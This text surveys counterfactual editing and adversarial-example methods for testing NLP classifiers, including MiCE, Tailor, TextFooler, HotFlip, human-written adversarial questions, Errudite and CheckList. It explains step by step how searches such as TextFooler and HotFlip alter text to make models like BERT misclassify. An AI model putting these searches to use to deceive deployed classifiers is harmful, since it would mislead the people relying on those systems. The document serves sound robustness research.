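A Polyjuice variant changes the target model's output only by chance. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes a two-stage program that searches for a small edit that does change the output.

In the first stage, MiCE hides the words that most influence the target model, according to a gradient-based attribution score, and trains an editor, a version of T5, to restore them. The editor also receives the text's label, so it learns which words tend to go with which label.

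In the second stage, MiCE hides influential words in the text that the user wants to explain and gives the editor the label that the target model should predict instead. The editor proposes 15 ways to fill the gaps, and MiCE runs the target model on each. It varies the share of hidden words, up to 55%, to find a small share that still flips the prediction. If no version flips the prediction, MiCE edits the three most promising ones again, for at most three rounds.

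On film reviews, MiCE flipped every prediction and changed 17.3% of the words on average. On newsgroup messages, where the task was to identify the topic, it flipped 99.2% of predictions and changed 26.1% of the words. On multiple-choice reading questions, it flipped 91.5% and changed 33.1%. The labels helped keep the edits small. When the researchers withheld them at both stages, MiCE still flipped nearly every film-review prediction but changed 36.9% of the words.

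MiCE took about 15 seconds to edit one review. It needs gradients, so a tester can't use it on a model with only black-box access. It also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit.

One reviewer praised a film's acting and characters and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the prediction went from positive to negative. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues looked at 902 edits that had changed no more than 5% of the words. Ratings were among the tokens that MiCE removed or inserted far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. The classifier seemed to rely on the number when there was one, and perhaps to ignore the rest of the review.

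### A flipped prediction is not a flipped label

After MiCE's edit, the review still reads as praise. The prediction flipped, but most readers would say that the correct label did not. If a task has two labels and the model was right about the original, an edit can have four results:

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label stays the same** | The model is right | Failure: the model reacted to something irrelevant |
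| **Correct label flips** | Failure: the model overlooked something relevant | The model is right |

The share of edits that flip a model's prediction doesn't measure how often the model fails. If every edit flips the prediction, the model may have been right every time or wrong every time, depending on whether the edits also changed the correct label.

A flipped prediction can even correct the model's mistake on the original sentence. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its prompts with the premise "An animal is running outside" and the hypothesis "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field". In the illustration, the model answers that the hypothesis follows. This is wrong because the animal might be a horse. The model then changes "An animal" to "A cat" and answers that the hypothesis doesn't follow.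 Its prediction flipped even though the correct answer was "no" for both premises.

To explain a model's decision, a tester needs edits that flip the prediction, which can be checked by running the model on the edited text. A tester looking for failures also needs the correct label for each edited text. The target model can't supply that label because the test checks whether its predictions are correct.

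Even people can disagree about the label. The labels in the film-review dataset come from the reviewers' own ratings, with 7 or more counted as positive and 4 or less as negative. By that rule, the review that ends in "4/10" is negative and the classifier is right, but someone judging by the text would say the classifier made a mistake. A tester has to choose a rule before calling the result a failure.

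### Tailor: controlling the meaning

MiCE's user chooses the prediction but not the edit that produces it. *Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the user specify the change in meaning, without using the target model. It first labels the parts of a sentence by their roles. In "In the operating room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the doctor is the agent (who acts), the athlete is the patient (who is acted on) and the operating room is the location.

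The user then changes these roles, the words that must appear in them, the verb's tense or voice, or the order of the parts. Swapping the agent and the patient gives "the athlete comforted the doctor". Changing the location to a time but keeping the word "in" can give a sentence that begins "In the midst of the earthquake". The user can combine several of these changes in one edit.

A language model tends to write what is likely, so it may have a doctor comfort an athlete even when instructed to write the reverse. Ross, Wu and colleagues therefore trained Tailor on 223,000 examples of instructions with matching sentences and 541,000 with mismatched sentences, penalising it for producing the mismatched ones. This raised the share of sentence parts with the requested role from 60.3% to 70.5%, and the share with the requested content from 45.1% to 64.5%. The penalty may also be why Tailor sometimes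 produces gibberish, since using very unlikely words is one way to avoid a penalised sentence.

The researchers used Tailor to write contrast sets for four tasks. Tailor produced at least one edit that changed the correct answer and needed no more than minor fixes for 65% to 82% of the original items, depending on the task. Two of the researchers judged the edits. They inspected up to ten candidates per item for the grammar task, which had the 65% rate, but only one per item for the other tasks.

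### Prompted language models

Polyjuice, MiCE and Tailor required researchers to train a generator. In most recent work, researchers instead ask a general-purpose language model for the edit in plain English. Users need no paired sentences or control codes and can describe a change that nobody planned for. Li, Xu and colleagues ran an early test of this approach in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023). They found it promising for most language tasks but weaker on complex ones, such as identifying how two named things are related.

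*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) shows how little preparation a language model needs to write counterfactual sentences. The researchers took 500 items with each label from SNLI, an inference dataset, and told Gemini 1.5 Pro to make "the minimal necessary changes to create an explicit contradiction", or another intended relation. They reviewed 10% of the results by hand and accepted the intended labels for the rest. If any of those unreviewed labels are wrong, a target model that answers correctly would be marked wrong.

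### How researchers score the edits

Recent evaluations mostly measure whether an edit flips the label or prediction, how large it is and how fluent the result is. For $N$ originals $x_i$ with edited versions $x'_i$, the flip rate of a model $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they don't. Some papers call this "validity" or "faithfulness", which can mislead a reader who takes a valid edit to be one with the right label.

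The usual measure of size is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Changing "It is great for kids" to "It is great for no one" takes one substitution and one insertion, a distance of 2. MiCE's evaluation divides the distance by the length of the original, which gives 2/5, or 0.40. Kalyvas and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer text, which would give 2/6, or 0.33, if counted in words. So scores from different papers are not always comparable.

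Edit distance treats all words alike, so many papers add semantic similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. *iFlip* (2026), which presents a method for improving counterfactuals through repeated feedback, uses semantic similarity to measure how small an edit is. But a high score doesn't mean the two texts agree. In Kalyvas and colleagues' experiments, the largest models' edits to film reviews scored between 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1, even though the edits were meant to reverse the sentiment.

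For fluency, *iFlip* and *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of compressed models, both use perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model, often GPT-2, gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity usually goes with natural wording, but it rewards predictable sentences. An unusual and perfectly grammatical edit can score badly, and those are often the edits a tester wants. The evaluations of MiCE and Tailor used a ratio instead, dividing a language model's average error on the edited text by its error on the original. Both came out near 1, so the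 edits were about as natural as the texts they started from.

### Who decides the correct label

People labelled the variants that Polyjuice generated. To save labour, many projects now use a language model for this step. In *FitCF* (2025), the same model writes the edit and checks whether the label has changed, so an error in interpreting the text can affect both steps.

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 native English speakers. Five language models each wrote edits using two prompting methods, which gave ten sets of edits for each of three datasets, and people labelled 45 edits from each set. Even the best judge's estimate of the share of labels that had flipped differed from the human figure by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

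The direction of the judge models' error depended on the task. For sentences from film reviews, people found that between 42% and 73% of the edits had changed the label, and the judges' counts were usually higher, often by 20 points or more. A judge model may count the label as changed when an edit makes a harsh sentence milder, while a person still reads the sentence as negative. For SNLI, people found that every edit in all ten sets had changed the label, while the judges' counts were between 14 and 62 points lower. The perfect scores are surprising because the participants agreed with one another only moderately across the study. Part of the gap may come from how they approached the task.

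The judge models that best matched people's judgments of edits came from a different model family than the generator and had no extra training on the dataset. Judges with that training were generally the most accurate on ordinary test items but among the worst at matching people on edits. Wang and colleagues conclude that the process still needs human oversight. They did not test proprietary models, and newer judges may do better.

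### Can a model write an edit that changes its own answer?

A chat model can also be both the classifier and the writer of the counterfactual. The tester asks it to classify a text, edit the text so that its own answer would change, and then classify the edited version. If the model could do this reliably with small edits, a tester could learn what its answers depend on by asking it.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven open models could edit a text so that their own answer would change to a specified one, using six datasets. On film-review sentences, five of the seven models reached the intended answer with more than 90% of their edits. On school mathematics problems, no model did so with more than 13%. In one problem, a box starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains another 2 pounds and then doubles, which makes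 16. A Llama model had to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22, when 3.5 pounds would have given 25. It then answered the edited problem with 26.

The result also depended on whether the model could still see the earlier conversation. One Mistral model's success rate on the mathematics problems was 0% in a fresh conversation and 86% when it could still see the original answer and the instruction to edit. The arithmetic was the same in both cases, so the model was probably taking the target number from the conversation. Testers should therefore run the edited text in a fresh conversation.

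A flip is also easy to achieve with a drastic edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how much larger the edits were than they had to be. For ordinary text this is practically impossible because there are too many possible edits to try. They used short descriptions of people and houses with only a few features, so they could run the model on every combination. One dataset had 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 descriptions, and the model had to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000. This let them find the nearest description $z_M$ that flipped the model's prediction for an original $z$. They then calculated the excess distance of the model's own edit $z'$:

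$$d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

On this scale, 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset. If the nearest flip is 0.05 away and the model's edit is 0.21 away, the excess is 0.16.

That was the average excess for OpenAI's o3 on the income data. All of o3's edits flipped its prediction, but the average excess was 0.42 on the house price data and 0.50 on the heart disease data. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That edit shows that o3 predicts a high price for a very large house, but it doesn't show the point at which its prediction changes.

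When Mayne and colleagues asked the models for the smallest edit that would work, the edits were too small. On the income data, the average success rate across seven models fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. No model found the smallest edit that worked for more than 32% of the descriptions in any dataset.

Some of the models could compare distances almost perfectly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failure. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the edited description, and often treated the classifier as a different system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

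Larger models may be better at flipping their own answers. In the main results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model succeeded more often in 12 of 18 comparisons between two models from the same developer. The smaller model did so in five, and one was a tie. The paper nevertheless states that smaller models tended to do better. Kalyvas and colleagues found a clearer trend in September 2026 with ten Llama and Qwen models of between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Flip rates ranged from 3% to more than 90% and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The study measured how much of the original text survived but did not test whether a smaller edit would have worked, so its finding is compatible with that of Mayne and colleagues. Neither study tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

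Kalyvas and colleagues also checked whether the models edited the words that people had marked as the reasons for the correct label. The score is the fraction of edits that fell on marked words, $TP/(TP+FP)$, where $TP$ is the number that did and $FP$ is the number that didn't. For the largest models it was about 50% to 59%, averaged over three kinds of prompt. An edit with a low score can still be a good explanation, since the model may rely on words that people consider irrelevant, as MiCE's film-review classifier did with ratings.

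In one kind of prompt, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then edited only those. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, this raised the average share of edits on words that people had marked as reasons for the label from about 40% to 46%. The edits changed the model's answer 63% of the time on average, compared with 62% for a plain request. For the two largest Qwen models, the edits to film reviews matched people's reasons more closely, but this flip rate fell by about 10 points.

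## Adversarial examples made by search programs and by people

MiCE searches for an edit that flips the prediction, whether or not the correct label also changes. An adversarial search looks for an edit that flips the prediction without changing the correct label, so every edit it finds should cause the target model to make an error. An adversarial example is an input that someone wrote or searched for to make the model give a wrong answer. Most of the studies below date from 2017 to 2022, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

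### The four parts of a search

A sentiment classifier based on BERT was 99% confident that "Perfect performance by the actor" was positive. When a search program changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", the classifier was 100% confident that the phrase was negative. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, use this example to introduce a free Python library that rebuilds 16 published searches from four interchangeable parts:

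- The goal defines success. It can be any wrong label, a particular wrong label or, for a translation program, a translation in which every word has changed.
- The transformation is the set of allowed changes, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym or two neighbouring letters for each other.
- The constraints reject unwanted changes, for example those that alter the part of speech or make the sentence too different from the original.
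- The search method decides which changes to try, and in what order.

Four of the searches, all of which can aim for any wrong label, differ in the other parts:

| Search | Allowed changes | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Swap a word for a similar one | Similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence | Start with the most important words |
| Genetic | Swap a word for a similar one | Similar word, fluent result, limited share of words | Combine and alter the best versions so far |
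| HotFlip (for words) | Swap a word, guided by gradients | Similar word, same part of speech, limited number of words | Keep several promising versions at each step |
| DeepWordBug | Insert, delete, swap or replace letters | Limited edit distance | Start with the most important words |

Separating the search method from the constraints makes comparisons fairer, because a better search or looser constraints can raise the success rate. TextFooler's designers had reported that it succeeded more often than the genetic search. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) then tested both search methods on film-review sentences, using TextFooler's constraints for each. The genetic method succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's own method 91.1%. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser constraints. The genetic method was much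 slower, though, and ran the target model about 42 times as often.

### One sentence through TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for black-box access, so it needs the target model's confidence scores but not its gradients. In one of their examples, the target model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, which correctly labelled the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" as negative.

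TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word $w$ from the sentence $X$, runs the model on what remains and calculates

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

where $F_Y$ is the model's score for the correct label. Suppose the negative score is 0.90 for the full sentence and 0.65 without "contrived". The importance of "contrived" is then 0.25. If deleting a word flips the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word up the ranking. It leaves out very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

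It then works down the ranking. For "contrived", the steps are:

1. Find up to 50 words with a similar meaning, using numerical representations of words that place synonyms close together.
2. Discard any that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining word into the sentence, and discard it if a separate language model rates the new sentence as too different in meaning.
4. Run the target model on each version that is left. If any version flips the prediction, return the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the negative score most and go on to the next word.

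In this case the search replaced three words, changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". If these replacements had lowered the negative score to 0.75, then 0.58, then 0.46, the search would have stopped after the third, because the positive score would then have been higher. A reader would still take the new sentence as a complaint.

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test items from each of several datasets. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% on full-length film reviews, with 6.1% of the words changed, and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, with 18.5% changed. The search ran BERT an average of 1,134 times per film review and 60 times per SNLI item, whose sentences are much shorter.

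TextFooler looks only for models that react to something irrelevant, so it would not find the failure on "It is great for no one".

### Gradients and reusable rules

Trying every possible change is slow. In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, there are 13,800 ways to replace a single character. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimates the effect of all of them from one run of the model and one gradient calculation. For replacing character $a$ at position $i$ with character $b$, the estimate is

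$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

where $J$ is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and $x_i^{(a)}$ is 1 if the character at position $i$ is $a$ and 0 otherwise. HotFlip picks the replacement with the largest value. If one change isn't enough, it keeps the ten most promising versions and looks for the next change in each. The values are only estimates, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing a character is a large one.

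In one example, a news classifier was 57% confident that a story about the township of Soweto belonged under "World". After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier was 95% confident that the story was about science and technology. Such changes had little effect on people, whose median accuracy at sorting the stories was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions.

Replacing whole words was harder. With one or two replacements under strict constraints on meaning and grammar, HotFlip could make a sentiment classifier mislabel only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had originally labeled correctly. Like MiCE, HotFlip needs the model's gradients.

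TextFooler and HotFlip produce one altered text at a time. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a program meant to find rewrites that work on many inputs. The program needs only black-box access to the model. According to the summary in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), it takes a sentence that the model gets right, paraphrases it until the prediction changes, and then turns the difference between the two versions into candidate rules. If changing "What colour" to "Which colour" flipped an answer, one candidate would be to replace "what" with "which" before any noun.

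The program discards rules that tend to change a sentence's meaning, then picks a small set that together flip as many predictions as possible without overlapping much. A person then decides which rules expose a bug. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that the program's rules succeeded more often than rules written by experts. A rule is also easier to act on than a single example, because the person reviews one rule instead of hundreds of altered sentences.

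### How often the examples are valid

The main weakness of automatic search is that the program can't check whether the correct label has stayed the same, so it relies on the constraints to preserve it. In one case, TextFooler turned praise for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its prediction to negative, and the program counted this as a success, though most readers would probably also judge the new phrase negative.

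Jin and colleagues asked people to judge 100 film reviews and 100 SNLI examples that TextFooler had altered. They gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples. They also rated the altered film reviews 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to the originals.

Morris and colleagues suspected that people call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. In their re-evaluation, they asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set the threshold at an average of 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic search's had more errors than the original text.

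They then gave TextFooler stricter limits on the similarity of words and sentences, and added the grammar checker. The average rating for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, depending on the dataset. The success rate collapsed:

| Dataset | Original constraints | Stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
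| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Strict limits also reject some valid examples, so the difference between the columns is not the share of invalid ones. But the examples that pass are more convincing. In one, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switches BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

A change in meaning matters to a tester mainly if it changes the correct label. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) measured both kinds of change. Four programs generated 8,000 test cases from five datasets covering sentiment, inference and duplicate questions, and reported 3,262 errors. Three people judged each of 500 reported errors, at a total cost of £300. The judges found that 71% of the edits failed to preserve the meaning, 57% read unnaturally, and only 15% both preserved the meaning and read naturally. In 44% of cases,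 the judges' answer differed from the label the program had assumed, so the reported error was a false alarm.

If the sample is typical, about 1,800 of the 3,262 reported errors were genuine. The paper gives 1,435 as the number of genuine errors, but that is 44% of the total, which is the share of false alarms.

The risk that swapping a word will make the original label wrong depends on the task. Changing "British" to "Welsh" rarely affects the sentiment of a sentence, but in an inference task it can change how the premise relates to the hypothesis. In one test case, a premise about British action became one about Welsh action while the hypothesis stayed the same, so the original label no longer applied.

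Huang and colleagues also built a filter, AEON, that scores each test case for meaning and naturalness. Two texts that differ by one word look very similar overall, so AEON also compares the few words around each change. This helps with words that have several senses. In a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in, a program had changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted", although the two words are synonyms only in the legal sense. To score naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and checks the probability a language model assigns to it in that position.

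Filtering with AEON cut the share of false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. A tester would still have to check the remaining cases by hand, since about one in four would be a false alarm. A newer language model could judge the labels, but the judge models that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested often disagreed with people.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) also reports that most of the search methods it tested fooled their target classifiers, but often with unnatural text that did not properly keep the original label. To build the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), researchers ran 14 kinds of attack on a standard set of language tasks and had crowdworkers check the examples. The language models of the time still performed poorly after invalid examples were removed.

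### People and programs swapping words

People might preserve a text's meaning better than search programs do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave 43 crowdworkers film reviews and asked them to fool a RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and had to keep the meaning and grammar intact. The interface coloured each word by its influence on the prediction and showed the classifier's new confidence after every change. Four search programs also tried to fool the classifier using the same 170 reviews. A separate group of people then rated the sentiment of the results.

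| | Predictions flipped | Flipped examples that kept their sentiment | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The runs are for examples that flipped the prediction and kept the sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough share of reviews for which each method found a valid failure: about 28% for people, 33% for the genetic search, 35% for BAE, 82% for SememePSO and 92% for TextFooler. The true shares may differ because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly mid-scale.

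People needed far fewer runs, which Mozes and colleagues present as the main advantage of using people. But that count excludes the runs needed to colour the words, and people's time is expensive. The workers spent an average of 111 minutes on their four reviews and were paid $12.40 each, which also covered three practice tasks. Each valid failure cost roughly $11. Researchers with experience in language processing had an even lower success rate than the crowdworkers.

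One review called a film "one of the dullest movies" the writer had seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which is closer to an opposite than a synonym, and the model's prediction flipped to positive. People still gave the altered review the lowest possible sentiment rating, presumably because the rest of it was so negative. A long review can keep its sentiment after a bad substitution, which helps explain how TextFooler's examples can preserve labels well but meaning badly. In a short inference item, such a substitution often changes the correct label.

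The rules of the task favoured the programs, which can try hundreds of synonyms. People may be better at rephrasing a sentence or thinking of a new situation. When the workers could write a review from scratch, they fooled the classifier 80% of the time.

### Quiz writers who see what the model relies on

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, had people write adversarial examples. They recruited question writers for Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues that get steadily easier, and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As a writer typed, the interface showed the target model's top five guesses, the point at which it first got the answer right and the words that had most influenced it.

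In one example, a question writer starts a question about the composer Johannes Brahms by mentioning Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answers correctly. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so they replace the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein". The model then answers Chopin. A later clue, the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", leads the model back to the right answer, so the writer puts the title in German.

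The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a retrieval system, which matches words in the question to stored text, and 406 against a neural network. They competed for prizes and had no time limit, so the study doesn't report how much time or money each question took. They could also submit questions that failed to fool the model.

The new questions were no harder for people than ordinary ones. In a test with 60 new questions and 60 from a high school championship, players answered 89.7% of the new ones correctly and 84.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the new ones earlier. The models did much worse on the new questions. A neural network that the question writers had never seen scored 54.1% on ordinary questions and 32.4% on those written against the retrieval system. The strongest Quizbowl program of the time had beaten a team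 of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the new ones.

Wallace and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 questions by what made them difficult, placing some in more than one group. Paraphrased clues were the most common, at 38%, and 25% of the questions required several steps of reasoning. One clue described a man by saying that the "I Have A Dream" speech took place at a building dedicated to him. The answer is Abraham Lincoln, but the model chose Martin Luther King Jr. Search programs that swap words could not have produced such a question.

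New clues, absent from the model's training data, accounted for 26%. An error on one of these may show only that the model lacks a fact. But adding a new clue could also make the neural network miss a connection it had made before. It linked "World Economic Herald" to Tiananmen Square, but failed to do so after an author added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joke name for a poster of communist leaders with progressively less facial hair.

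Several authors said in interviews that the interface was most useful for revealing overused clues. One hadn't realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a common clue for the Congress of Vienna until the model immediately produced the answer from it. The highlighting did not always help. One author repeatedly edited the highlighted words, failed to fool the neural network and gave up. The study had no comparison group that wrote without highlighting, so it can't show how much the highlighting helped beyond seeing the model's guesses.

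### A generator that suggests questions

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested whether a program could help ordinary crowdworkers write questions. The workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote questions about it and marked the answers in the text. In the adversarial settings, they earned a bonus for each valid question that the target model, a version of ELECTRA, got wrong. Three other workers checked each question. In total, 1,931 people took part, and the researchers collected 2,000 valid questions in each of 20 settings.

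In 18 of the settings, workers could ask a second language model to suggest a question, which they could accept, change or ignore. The researchers varied the order of the suggestions. They could start with the ones the generator considered most likely, or with the ones the target model answered worst. In some settings, the program suggested the answer too. These are the results for a generator trained on questions that people had written to fool earlier models:

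| Help for the worker | Valid questions the model got wrong | Median time per question | Time per valid failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86% | 61.5 seconds | 81 minutes |
| Questions, most likely first | 3.09% | 54.2 seconds | 41 minutes |
| Questions, worst answered first | 6.30% | 63.9 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Questions and answers, worst answered first | 9.46% | 44.2 seconds | 11 minutes |

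The suggestions thus cut the time per failure by about 86%. Much of the gain came from running the target model on the suggestions in advance and first showing workers the questions it answered worst. Some suggestions are bad questions, so workers also have to discard or repair them. This is a sensible division of work, because the program can find wrong answers quickly and a person can tell whether the question was fair.

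Workers often wrote without help, requesting fewer than one suggestion per question on average, even in the settings with suggested answers. Bartolo and colleagues wanted better training data, so they measured how well the questions trained models, not whether workers came to understand the target model. A worker who accepts a ready-made question may learn less than a quiz writer who worked out which clue gives the answer away. Wu and colleagues had a similar worry about Polyjuice.

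### From an example to an explanation

A valid adversarial example proves that the model can fail on a particular input, and sometimes it also suggests why. One of HotFlip's examples comes from a negative review that says "Enigma" is a good name for a film so obtuse. Changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the classifier, which suggests that it gives too much weight to strongly positive words, whatever they describe. The change from "film" to "films" shows that the classifier is inconsistent but doesn't suggest why, since there is no obvious reason to expect the plural to matter.

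When a search changes several words, the tester can restore the original words one at a time. The review with "engineered circumstances" and "fully" has three replacements, so only six versions contain one or two of them. Running all six would show which combinations flip the prediction, but not whether the classifier associates "engineered" with praise or has seen the word too rarely to handle it well.

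TextFooler's figures measure how often the program could find at least one altered version that the model got wrong, after choosing the most damaging words and replacements, so they are not the model's failure rate on ordinary text. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full search. Even the random version picked the most damaging synonym for each word, so typical rewording would probably lower accuracy less. A failed search doesn't prove that a model is reliable either. The stricter version of TextFooler usually found nothing, but it tried only close synonyms, and Morris and colleagues point out that BERT might still fail on careful paraphrases.

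Another test is to run the same examples on a different model. Jin and colleagues took full-length film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT and gave them to an LSTM. It classified 85.1% of them correctly, not far below its 89.8% on ordinary reviews, so most of these failures seem to come from something particular to BERT rather than from the texts being hard to classify. On SNLI, two other models got only 54.6% and 58.2% of the examples altered to fool BERT right. The models may share a weakness, such as relying on shortcuts in SNLI's training data, but some of the altered examples may also have had the wrong label.

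## From a single failure to a tested pattern

One wrong output may be a quirk of one sentence. To find out whether it belongs to a pattern, a tester has to define the pattern, collect inputs that fit it and count how many the model gets wrong. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) looked at ten papers in which researchers had sorted a model's errors by hand. The samples contained 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. They also left out similar inputs that the model had got right, so they couldn't show how often the suspected cause was present without leading to an error.

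### Errudite: one query and one rewrite

Errudite is an interactive program that lets a tester write a suspected cause of errors as a query, collect every matching case in a dataset and apply the same edit to all of them. Wu and colleagues demonstrate it on BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers questions by selecting text from a passage. One question was who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*. The passage credits Murray Gold, but BiDAF chose John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996. Perhaps the model had learned to answer "who" questions with a person's name, but the presence of another name in the passage led it to the wrong one.

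The query for this explanation has four conditions:

1. The correct answer is a named entity, such as a person, a date or a number.
2. The passage contains other entities of the same type.
3. The model's answer is also of that type.
4. The model's answer has no words in common with the correct one.

It matched 192 cases, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors, which looks like support for the explanation. But the last condition lets in only errors. To include the successes, Wu and colleagues added the conditions one at a time and measured how often BiDAF's answer was exactly right:

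| Cases included | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The answer is an entity | 80% |
| The passage also contains others of the same type | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of that type | 88% |

The figures suggest only weakly that other entities in the passage hardly lower accuracy, because the 79% group is part of the 80% group. If nearly every passage contains a second entity, the two figures have to be close, so accuracy on passages without one would be a better comparison. The rise to 88% shows little, since the condition on the answer's type can only remove wrong answers.

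To test the cause more directly, Errudite replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with "#" in each of the 192 passages and reran the model. BiDAF switched to the correct answer in 48% of them and to a different wrong answer in 29%, almost always another entity of the right type. In the other 23%, it picked the same place in the passage and answered "#", so something other than the replaced words must have led it there. Distraction therefore seems to explain many of these errors, even if most passages with a possible distractor cause no such error.

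Ten people who had built question-answering models each used Errudite for 90 minutes. They first tried to reproduce error categories from an earlier paper on BiDAF, in which researchers had labelled 50 errors by hand. One category was answers with imprecise boundaries, such as a correct phrase with an extra word. On average, the participants rated their own versions of this category 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy, yet the versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One participant allowed an answer to be up to two words off at each end, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer. Both are reasonable readings of "imprecise", and the participants would not have seen the difference if they had sorted the errors by hand.

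The participants then explored BiDAF freely and reported 2.1 findings each on average. They rated the query language 4.8 for usefulness and the rewrite rules 3.6, and a few worried that a rewrite might have side effects. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these findings they would have made with their usual methods.

### CheckList: capabilities and types of test

Errudite suits a tester who has already noticed a failure. CheckList, a method and free program by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, helps a tester decide where to look. The tester fills in a grid. Each row is a capability that the task requires, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

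- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. For example, a sentiment classifier should not label "The food is not poor" as negative.
- An invariance test applies a label-preserving edit, such as changing the city in a tweet to an airline, and the prediction should stay the same.
- A directional expectation test applies an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

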